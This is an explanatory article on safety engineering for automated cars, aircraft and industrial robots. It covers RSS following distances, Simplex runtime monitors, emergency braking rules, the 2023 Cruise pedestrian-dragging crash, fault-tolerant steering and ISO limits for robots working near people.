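The longer the required gap, the fewer cars fit on a road. The table gives the gap at 25 m/s for several sets of parameters, and the resulting flow if each car is 5 m long and follows at exactly that gap. In all rows, a = 2 m/s².

| ρ | b | B | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58 m | 1,420 |
| 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 99 m | 870 |
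| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | unlimited | 97 m | 880 |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m | 2,570 |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 16 m | 4,300 |

A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour, so a fleet using the first row would worsen congestion. Human drivers achieve the higher flow partly by following more closely than would be safe if the car ahead made an emergency stop.

Harder braking shortens the safe gap more than faster computing does. Raising b from 4 to 6 m/s² nearly halves the gap, whereas even a response time of zero would leave it at 39 m. But a car whose gap assumes braking at 6 m/s² has to brake that hard whenever the gap becomes unsafe, for instance after another driver cuts in. This is unpleasant for the passengers and dangerous if the driver behind is following too closely. A very large gap is also a problem, because other drivers move into it and the car has to drop back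 again.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020) defends moderate values by comparison with human drivers, who don't expect the car ahead to brake as hard as a racing car. The comparison is fair, but moderate values mean accepting a small number of crashes to keep traffic moving. RSS expresses that choice in a few numbers that a regulator can debate, which is an advantage over a neural network that has learned its following distance from examples.

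### A simple controller in reserve

To enforce a rule like this, engineers use a runtime monitor, which is a simple, separately checked component that watches a complex controller and overrides it when a safety limit is about to be crossed. A common design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024) combine it with RSS in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*. It has three parts:

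- An advanced controller, such as a neural network, normally drives the car. Nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- A baseline controller follows a few fixed rules, such as braking at a constant rate. It may be slow or uncomfortable, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify.
- A decision module chooses in every cycle which of the two is in control.

The hard part is deciding when to switch to the baseline controller. In one manoeuvre that Kobayashi and colleagues studied, a car has to stop at a chosen place on the hard shoulder. At 20 m/s with braking of 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop. The switch has to begin before only 50 m remain, because the advanced controller may be accelerating at that moment and the switch itself takes time.

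Suppose the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for another 0.2 s. It is then 46 m from the target and travelling at 20.4 m/s, so it needs 52 m to stop. Even though the baseline controller works exactly as its engineers verified, the car passes the target at about 25 km/h.

Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this by looking two cycles ahead. The decision module calculates where the car would be if it accelerated as hard as possible for both cycles. If the baseline controller could no longer stop the car in time from there, the module hands control to it immediately. The module returns control to the advanced controller only when the same calculation shows that this is safe. The car in the example would switch with about 56 m left if cycles lasted 0.1 s and with 116 m left if they lasted 1 s, so a slow monitor has to intervene much more often.

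They worked out this condition while proving the design in stages with Event-B, a method for building computer-checked models. The proof assumes the advanced controller may do anything the car can physically do, so it stays valid when the company retrains its network.

A Simplex design is only as good as its baseline controller. A controller that brakes in lane is easy to verify and works for most hazards, but it can leave a car stationary in the fast lane of a motorway. Pulling over is a better backup there, but it is much harder to verify because the car has to find gaps in other lanes.

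### Reachable sets and control barrier functions

The following-distance formula covers one lane and one vehicle ahead. For a junction or a crowded street, a monitor can calculate reachable sets, meaning all the places each road user could reach within a given time. For example, a pedestrian who moves at no more than 2 m/s will be within 3 m of her starting point after 1.5 s. The monitor accepts a planned path only if the car stays clear of these sets.

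The circles grow quickly. After 4 s this one has a radius of 8 m and covers an ordinary street, so a car that had to avoid it would barely move. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes two ways to keep the method usable. The calculation can leave out behaviour for which only the other person would be to blame, as RSS does, and the guarantee can be limited to the next one or two seconds. A car can extend that short guarantee by always ending its plan with a path to a safe stop.

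A control barrier function limits the controller gradually instead of switching it off. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive while the car is safe. For a stationary obstacle at distance D, a natural choice is the distance the car would have left after stopping:

h = D − v²/(2b)

The car then has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The spare distance may therefore shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out, so it never falls below zero. If u is the car's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − vu/b, and the inequality becomes

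u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At 20 m/s, with b = 4 m/s² and α = 1 per second, this gives the following limits.

| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance h | Limit on acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 m | 40 m | at most 4 m/s² |
| 70 m | 20 m | no acceleration |
| 60 m | 10 m | brake at 2 m/s² or harder |
| 50 m | 0 m | brake at 4 m/s² or harder |

The monitor passes the planner's command through unchanged if it is within the limit and otherwise reduces it to the nearest permitted value. The limit never requires a deceleration of more than 4 m/s², so the brakes can always meet it if the road has enough grip. The inequality also assumes that commands take effect immediately. With a delay of 0.5 s, the car would travel 10 m before it responded, so engineers have to allow for that distance as well.

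### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the most common monitor of this kind on the road. The human driver is the complex controller, and braking is the backup.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has reduced crashes substantially. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found in 2017 that cars with AEB and a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as similar cars without them. In 2022, Cicchino found that pedestrian AEB reduced pedestrian crashes by 27%, but found no benefit on unlit roads at night. Buyers who chose the system may have been more careful drivers, although that wouldn't explain why the benefit disappeared on unlit roads.

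High speed poses a different problem, because AEB must brake while the driver still has time to steer. To avoid a stationary car by braking at 8 m/s², AEB must start 0.9 s before the predicted collision at 50 km/h, but 1.7 s before it at 100 km/h. Moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 s at either speed. The last moments to brake and to steer are therefore about the same at 50 km/h, but at 100 km/h AEB must brake 0.8 s before the last moment to steer. Some of the drivers it interrupts would have steered around the car.

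According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The car must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for vehicles and 45 mph (72 km/h) for pedestrians, even if it can't avoid the collision. In two tests for false alarms, the car must drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking noticeably.

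NHTSA issued its automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule in 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, it proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. For small manufacturers, the deadline would move from 2030 to 2032, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that NHTSA proposed the extension because AEB performed poorly at high speeds and in low light in preliminary tests of 2025 models. NHTSA was also concerned that manufacturers might be unable to certify some cars and therefore unable to sell them.

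Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the group found the decision especially confusing because the government is trying to speed up the deployment of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. NHTSA originally estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. If that is right, a two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths, or fewer if some manufacturers meet the standard early.

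Almost all new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking, so the two positions differ only over its performance in the hardest conditions. The test results are a good reason to give manufacturers more time to meet the requirements at high speeds, where braking too readily is also dangerous, but a weaker reason to delay the requirements for pedestrians at night, when drivers are also least likely to see them.

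False activations are a particular danger for heavy vehicles. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' trade publication Land Line, describes a federal investigation into Freightliner trucks that began in May 2023 and is still open. Drivers made 18 complaints that their trucks had braked with nothing in the way, and some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. Other truckers blamed false braking on a bridge's shadow or a guardrail on a bend. The complaints don't give a rate of false braking, because nobody has reported how many miles the trucks drove. Nor has anyone reported how many crashes the same system prevented.

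*Vision Zero* (2019) proposes a version of RSS for human-driven cars that reduces sudden braking by slowing the car earlier and more gently, starting once the following distance is unsafe. Its mathematical guarantee applies only if everyone on the road complies.

### A monitor for unconscious pilots

A fighter pilot in a tight turn can lose consciousness as blood drains from the brain, and the aircraft may hit the ground before the pilot wakes up. Since 2014, the US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in its F-16s to prevent such crashes. The system compares a stored map of the terrain with the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately. When that path is about to come too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

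This is a Simplex switching rule with a pilot as the advanced controller. The system takes over shortly before recovery would become impossible. If it acted much earlier, it would keep interrupting pilots who were flying low on purpose, and they would switch it off. Its designers listed their requirements in order as do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions.

In 2016, a student pilot blacked out while turning an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The instructor, flying nearby, repeatedly shouted at the student to recover. The system took over at about 8,800 ft, when the aircraft was flying at more than 650 knots (1,200 km/h), and levelled it out at about 4,400 ft.

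By early 2019, the Air Force had credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven F-16s. There was no comparison group, and some of those pilots might have recovered on their own. But the system acts so late that a pilot who is awake and aware of the ground would normally have pulled up already, so most of the saves are probably genuine.

This success doesn't transfer directly to cars. An aircraft can rely on a terrain map because the ground doesn't move, and pulling up is nearly always safe because the sky above is usually empty. A car's hazards move, most of them aren't on any map, and hard braking may cause a rear-end collision.

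### An object that neither channel sees

A monitor can correct a planner that ignores a pedestrian, but only if the monitor has data about her. If both rely on the same list of detected objects and she isn't on it, the monitor can't calculate an RSS safe distance to her and approves a path that hits her. Auto GCAS likewise can't avoid a tower that is missing from its map.

A monitor can enforce only the rules it contains. The Waymo car that passed the school bus in Austin probably had a clear path, so a monitor that checked only distances would have allowed it to pass.

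Giving the monitor its own sensors partly remedies the problem of missed objects. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect every object. Their target is one fatality per billion hours of driving, a rate they consider far too low to prove by driving alone. If each subsystem makes a dangerous error in one hour out of about 30,000, and the errors are independent, both will err in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can measure an error rate of one in 30,000 hours with a feasible amount of recorded driving.

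The two subsystems meet the target only if their errors are independent. If 1% of one subsystem's errors coincide with an error in the other, both fail together about once in 3 million hours, roughly 300 times as often as the target allows. Errors probably coincide more often than that, because heavy rain impairs cameras and lidar at the same time, and two networks trained on similar pictures may both fail to recognise a person in an unusual costume. A self-test can detect a blocked or broken sensor, but not a pedestrian whom two working sensors have both missed. Testing each subsystem separately won't reveal shared errors either, so engineers have to record both on the same roads, in bad weather and at night, and count the objects that both miss.

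## What the vehicle does when its own parts fail

A safe-distance rule doesn't help a car whose brakes have stopped responding. In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup for many failures. If the power steering cuts out, for example, she can still turn the wheel with more effort. A driverless car needs its own backup, which must take over before the fault causes a crash.

### The time between a fault and a crash

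Suppose a car's steering computer freezes on a motorway. A safe outcome takes four steps:

1. The fault occurs, and the steering motor stops receiving commands.
2. The car detects the fault, for example because an expected message doesn't arrive.
3. Control switches to a backup.
4. The car drives on the backup until it reaches a stable state, usually a stop.

The fault-tolerant time interval is the time from a fault to the dangerous event it would cause if nothing intervened. *Fault Tolerance Time Interval* (Frese, Leonhardt and colleagues, 2020) says that the interval is an important part of ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in cars, but that the standard doesn't define it satisfactorily.

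A car 1.74 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.88 m to spare on each side. If its steering freezes on a straight road at 100 km/h while the car is pointing 2° away from the direction of the lane, it drifts sideways at 0.97 m/s and reaches the line in about 910 ms. If the backup needs 500 ms to straighten the car, about 410 ms remain to detect the fault and switch over.

Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues (2020) made the same calculation for bends in *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving*, using the same 500 ms. When the steering motor loses power in a bend, the forces on the tyres straighten the wheels, and the car continues straight towards the edge of its lane.

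| Bend radius | Speed | Time until the car leaves its lane | Time left to restore steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 380 m | 100 km/h | 0.99 s | 490 ms |
| 230 m | 80 km/h | 0.91 s | 410 ms |
| 88 m | 50 km/h | 0.74 s | 240 ms |

The slowest car has the least time because its bend is much tighter. The real times would be slightly longer, since the calculation treats the wheels as straightening instantly. Even so, a person couldn't serve as the backup, because drivers who only had to brake for a stop sign took 0.87 s on average, longer than any time in the last column.

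Kaihara and colleagues built a prototype with two steering computers. The backup constantly runs the same calculations as the main one, with the same timing, an arrangement called hot standby. It can therefore take over within 10 ms after a fault is detected, without jerking the wheel. A backup that had to start up first would probably be too late. The weakness of hot standby is that the two computers share data, so a corrupted value in one could reach the other.

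### Shutting down or carrying on

Engineers call a design fail-safe if it becomes safe by shutting down after a fault, fail-operational if it keeps working, and fail-degraded if it keeps working with reduced performance. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that publications often use these terms without defining them and that existing definitions are partly ambiguous. A manufacturer's claim that its steering is "fail-operational" therefore means little unless the manufacturer specifies which faults the steering can survive and for how long.

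Shutting down requires fewer parts than continuing to operate, and a steering motor without power can't steer the vehicle into a barrier. It suits a lane-keeping aid whose driver is holding the wheel. In a driverless car at 100 km/h, however, shutting down the steering creates the danger shown in the table above.

The backup can be less capable than the system it replaces. Stopping from 100 km/h at 4 m/s² takes about 7 s, and finding a place to pull over may take a minute or two. A small second computer that can only bring the car to a stop may be enough.

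A complete backup needs more than a second computer:

- **Brakes:** Ordinary cars already have two hydraulic circuits, but they rely on the driver's foot if the powered system fails. A driverless car needs a second unit that can build up brake pressure by itself.
- **Steering:** The prototype's motor has two sets of windings, each with its own electronics, so either can turn the wheels.
- **Power:** Two supplies need to be isolated from each other, or a short circuit in one can drain both.
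- **Communication:** Commands need a second route to the brakes and steering in case a cable or network fails.

### Failures with a shared cause

Duplicate steering channels have the same weakness as duplicate sensors, because water in a shared connector or the same software bug can disable both at once. The table shows how often both channels would fail in the same hour if each fails once in 100,000 hours.

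| Share of failures that disable both channels | Both fail about once in | Improvement over one channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 billion hours | 100,000 times |
| 0.1% | 100 million hours | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 10 million hours | 100 times |
| 10% | 1 million hours | 10 times |

If 1% of failures disable both channels, duplication loses 99.9% of its theoretical benefit. A third identical channel would hardly help, because the same water or software bug could disable it too. Channels that differ from each other help more. They should have separate wiring, locations and power supplies, and ideally software from separate teams. This costs more and gives engineers two designs to verify. The true share of double failures is hard to measure, because they are too rare to count during development.

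### Stopping in lane, pulling over or continuing slowly

A car that can't complete its trip has to reach a minimal risk condition. BSI, the British standards body, first defined this in *Minimal risk condition* (2020) as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. Five months later, it redefined the term as a stable, stopped condition, as SAE does. The newer definition is more accurate, because a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is far from the lowest possible risk.

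The best response to a fault depends on what still works. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, sorted faults into five degraded states and published them in a regulatory filing (Cruise, 2024).

| State | Fault | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Harmless for now | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, with tighter limits if needed, and return for repair |
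| 3 | Driving ability at risk | Pull over and park |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually on the secondary system and steer clear of junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in lane |

Stopping in lane needs the least sensing and steering, but leaves the car in other drivers' way. Pulling over may require changing lanes, which is dangerous if the fault has disabled the sensors on that side. Continuing slowly lets the car avoid stopping in a bad place, but it relies on damaged equipment for longer.

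That extra time may carry little risk. Driving 2 km to a motorway exit at 40 km/h takes 3 minutes. If the backup fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of it failing in those 3 minutes is about one in 2 million. Stopping in a live motorway lane is almost certainly more dangerous. The calculation only holds if the first fault doesn't make the second more likely, so a car with an overheating computer should stop much sooner.

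### Fallback in the 2026 UN rules

UN Regulation 185, adopted in June 2026, uses the term mitigated risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the requirements specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where. Under the proposed guidance, a car in this condition should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. It might stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking space. The car can therefore continue slowly to reach the condition, but it has not reached it until it stops.

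Some of the late amendments before adoption changed the fallback requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an amendment to the parallel global technical regulation under which the manufacturer describes how the system responds to failures. The response can include fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems or removing automated functions.

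This flexibility makes sense because no single stopping place suits every fault and road, but it makes bad choices harder to identify. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International noted in April that the text didn't define an unsafe location or require a report when a car stopped in one. GlobalAutoRegs also records that in September the UK was still listing open questions about how to define the condition and what the car must do after reaching it.

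According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's new mandatory standard requires the system in a level 3 car to aim for a roadside stop that doesn't obstruct traffic, or at least to stop in its lane if a severe failure makes pulling over unsafe. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car without passengers stopped, then drove on with a pedestrian trapped underneath it. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, both included in a filing by Cruise.

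The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a pedestrian started crossing on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crossing; the Cruise car is accelerating through 9 km/h |
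| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane; its speed is now 22 km/h |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over |
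| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h, and she was severely injured. The Nissan's driver fled.

Exponent concluded that the first impact might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. Koopman points to a calculation in the same analysis showing that braking when she entered the car's lane would have prevented contact. The speeds and distances suggest this would have required a very fast response. At 8 m/s², the car needed 4.2 m to stop, which left a total delay of about 0.28 s before braking. With the 0.47 s delay estimated earlier for a typical car, it would still have hit her, but at about 18 km/h instead of 30.

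Koopman also argues that the danger was visible sooner. At 4.8 s before its own impact, the car had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but the software didn't consider that the two might collide. Slowing down then would have made the rest much easier.

A separate error caused the second movement. The software determined where an impact had occurred from the tracked positions of nearby objects just before it. The pedestrian was lying so close to the car that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane.

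The car was already in the outermost lane when it stopped, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the stopping place and moved the car. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. A check on wheel rotation ended the movement. Without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 30 m.

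Pulling over after a crash clears the road for ambulances and reduces the risk of another collision, and San Francisco officials had criticised Cruise for cars that blocked traffic. But the car stood still for only 0.05 s, and it was already moving when remote staff connected, within 5 s of the impact. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, and not move until the position of every nearby pedestrian is clear, including anyone who might be under the car. The wait would block the road for a few seconds. Exponent likewise concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

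In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles because, according to NHTSA, it could make a car pull over after a collision instead of staying put. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October and accused the company of failing to disclose that a car had dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first meetings with regulators. Cruise planned to rely on a video to show it, but connection problems interrupted the video and nobody pointed out the dragging. The investigators found no proof of intentional deception.

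European rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h, are stricter after damage. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a car that sustains recognised damage must go directly to a minimal risk condition, and it may leave that condition once a driver takes the wheel. A version of this rule for street driving would also have to require the car to stay where it first stopped, because Cruise reached a minimal risk condition by pulling over.

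### Faults that raise no alarm

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the Cruise collision. Every part worked as designed, so a monitor that checks for broken parts would have detected nothing. Some physical faults are just as hard to detect, such as dirt on a camera that still delivers images on time.

Suppose dirt on a lens reduces the distance at which a car can recognise a pedestrian from 60 to 30 m. With a delay of 0.47 s before braking at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 80 km/h needs 41 m to stop, so it would hit the pedestrian at about 48 km/h, which could be fatal. If the car detected the dirt, it could slow to 66 km/h beforehand and be able to stop within 30 m.

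Software can check for dirt on a camera by measuring whether part of the image stays blurred while the car moves. It can also compare readings from different sensors, or check whether the camera detects traffic signs that are on the map. On the morning of the collision, the Cruise car had flagged its right front camera for recalibration. Technicians cleaned the sensor and completed calibration tests before noon. The car's self-check worked, but it could not have caught the error in locating the pedestrian that night.

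To catch detections that are confident but wrong, the car needs to check whether the scene makes sense. A pedestrian who was a few metres away a second ago can't have vanished, so the car should become more cautious if it loses track of her. If a wheel spins after a collision without moving the car normally, something may be trapped. Engineers can write such rules only for situations they have thought of, and Cruise staff had called tracking a pedestrian through this kind of crash unrealistic.

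Backups also need checks, because a dead backup has no effect until the main system fails. Suppose a backup steering channel fails once in 100,000 hours and nobody tests it between services 1,000 driving hours apart. It would be dead 0.5% of the time on average, so the car would lose both channels about once in 20 million hours. That is 500 times as often as in the calculation for independent failures within the same hour. Testing the backup at every start removes most of that risk.

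Each added check also brings false alarms. If a car has 20 checks and each gives a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, the car has one every 50 hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving 10 hours a day would have 600 a day. Stopping in traffic for all of them would create a new hazard, so a car that gets a doubtful camera reading on an open road should usually slow down and check again. After a collision, the car has already stopped, and waiting for a person to look does far less harm than moving with someone underneath.

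## Robots that work close to people

A car that stops in traffic may create a new danger, but an industrial arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely at any moment. Engineers therefore keep people away from the arm, stop it when someone comes near, or limit how hard it can hit. Walking robots are harder to make safe because they need power to stay upright.

### Fences, light curtains and protective stops

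The simplest protection is a fence with a gate switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. Where workers need frequent access, for example to load parts, a light curtain can replace one side of the fence. If a person interrupts its beams, a safety controller triggers a protective stop, and the robot stays still until someone resets it. An emergency stop button can only supplement these protections, because someone has to press it in time.

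The curtain has to be far enough away for the arm to stop before the person reaches it. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give the formula from the standard ISO 13855:

S = KT + C

K is the person's assumed speed, which is 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand. T is the total time from when the beam is interrupted to when the robot stops, and C allows for how far a hand can reach through the curtain before it is detected. If T is 0.4 s and C is 0.13 m, the curtain must stand at least 0.77 m from the danger for a person walking in.

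Fences around robots protect people only while they stay outside. The safety researcher Larry Layne counted 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States from 1992 to 2017. Most involved stationary robots, and many happened during maintenance, which often has to be done inside the fence. The count doesn't give a death rate because nobody knows how many hours people spent near robots.

### Speed and separation monitoring

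With speed and separation monitoring, the robot keeps working while people are nearby, but slows or stops before they get too close. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, sets the minimum distance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the formula:

Sₚ = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Zᵣ

where

- Sₕ is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops
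- Sᵣ is how far the robot travels before it starts braking
- Sₛ is the robot's braking distance
- C allows for a hand or arm reaching in before the sensor detects it
- Z_d and Zᵣ allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) moved most of the specification's requirements into the new edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots. The separation distance is now in Annex L, which is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard.

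Suppose a person and a robot move towards each other, the person at 1.6 m/s and the robot at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to stop.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person's approach | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's braking distance | – | 0.15 m |
| Total before margins | – | 0.89 m |

The calculation resembles the RSS following distance, except that the person keeps approaching while the robot brakes. The person's walking accounts for 72% of the total distance, so stopping sooner helps much more than you would expect from the robot's short braking distance. Each extra 0.1 s of reaction time adds 0.26 m.

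*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the formula in reverse to find the highest safe speed for the current gap. With the same braking and no margins, the robot in the example could move at about 0.5 m/s when the person is 0.5 m away, but would have to be stationary at 0.16 m.

Many installations use a simpler rule. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner that monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at full speed when both are clear, slows in proportion to a person's distance as they cross the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field.

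The separation distance a robot needs depends heavily on how fast the person might move. For a small robot moving at 0.3 m/s, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a maximum human speed of 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. Its figures give a distance of about 0.35 m, including 0.12 m of margins. At a human speed of 1.6 m/s, the distance would be about 0.53 m, so a worker who lunges forward from 0.35 m away could reach the robot before it stops.

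The robot's own performance also changes with use. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which reaction time grows by 60 ms, braking weakens to 1.2 m/s² and sensing error grows by 0.10 m. The required distance rises by 0.956 m to about 2.86 m, and weaker braking causes 0.70 m of the increase. A person 2.0 m away, who had been just outside the limit, is now 0.86 m too close. The distance calculated at installation therefore needs checking again when the load changes or the brakes wear.

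### Limits on force

Some tasks require contact, such as guiding a part into place together. Power and force limiting lets the robot touch a person while moving, but caps the energy of the impact. In a simple model the body part acts as a spring, which gives a speed limit of

v = F/√(μk), with 1/μ = 1/mᵣ + 1/mₕ

where F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and mᵣ and mₕ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part.

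Suppose the force limit for a brief blow to the chest is 280 N, the chest's stiffness is 25 N/mm, and the body mass is 40 kg. A robot with an effective mass of 10 kg could then move at up to 0.63 m/s, and the impact would transfer about 1.6 J. If a heavy payload raised the effective mass to 50 kg, the speed limit would fall to 0.38 m/s.

This calculation covers only contact in which the person can recoil. Clamping a person between the robot and another surface is more dangerous because the motor can keep pushing. ISO/TS 15066 treats clamping separately, according to the definitions that Certifico reproduces. ISO's 2025 edition gives contact limits in Annex M, which is non-binding guidance.

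The new edition also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application. A soft, slow arm may be harmless when it carries a sponge but not when it carries a knife.

### Permitted rates of dangerous failure

A separation distance protects nobody if the scanner or the stop circuit has failed. ISO 13849 therefore rates each safety function by how often it may fail dangerously, meaning that it wouldn't work when someone needed it. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists the permitted rates, which convert to these intervals:

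| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for robot manufacturers, requires level d for most robots. Level b is enough for a robot whose arm weighs no more than 10 kg, pushes with no more than 50 N and moves no faster than 250 mm/s. If 1,000 robots each run for 4,000 hours a year, level d allows up to four dangerous failures a year. Most of these would injure nobody, provided that a self-test found the fault before someone entered the robot's work area.

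Engineers can calculate such a rate for a contactor, the relay-like switch that cuts a motor's power. Suppose 10% of contactors of one type have failed dangerously after a million switching cycles. The standard approximates the mean life as ten times that number of cycles, which is 10 million cycles, or 250 years at 40,000 cycles a year. Installing two contactors and checking both after each use lowers the rate much further. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency stop whose pair of contactors fails dangerously about once in 690 million hours. The whole chain from button to contactors fails dangerously about once in 136 million hours, which is better than level e requires.

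### Why a learned vision system is hard to rate

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that operators typically run the robot at a constant speed, slow enough for the worst collision possible in that robot cell. A neural network that located people's heads and hands in camera images could let the robot move faster whenever they were far enough away.

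Unlike a contactor, which wears out, a neural network may detect people correctly for months and then miss every worker in a new reflective jacket. A draft ISO technical report on calculating failure rates uses models that assume failures occur randomly at a constant rate, and tells users to check that this assumption fits their system. A network's error rate changes with what is in front of the camera.

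ISO 13849 treats software errors as systematic failures rather than random wear. Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1* describes design measures to avoid such failures. Engineers can apply many of these measures to ordinary code by reviewing each rule and testing each branch. But a neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, so reviewing its code reveals little about which people it will fail to detect.

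To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once in a million hours, testing alone would take about 3 million hours without one. One camera would need 340 years. A thousand cameras could finish in about four months, but someone would have to notice every miss. The result would also apply only to similar workplaces, and retraining the network would put the result in doubt.

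*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) proposes a framework intended to be certifiable. It flags images unlike the training data and predicts a region that should contain the person's future position a chosen percentage of the time. This is more useful than a single predicted position because the robot can avoid the whole region. However, the percentage doesn't measure how often the robot would fail. At ten predictions a second, regions that contain the person 99.9% of the time would be wrong about 36 times an hour, and designers would still have to show that almost none of those errors were dangerous.

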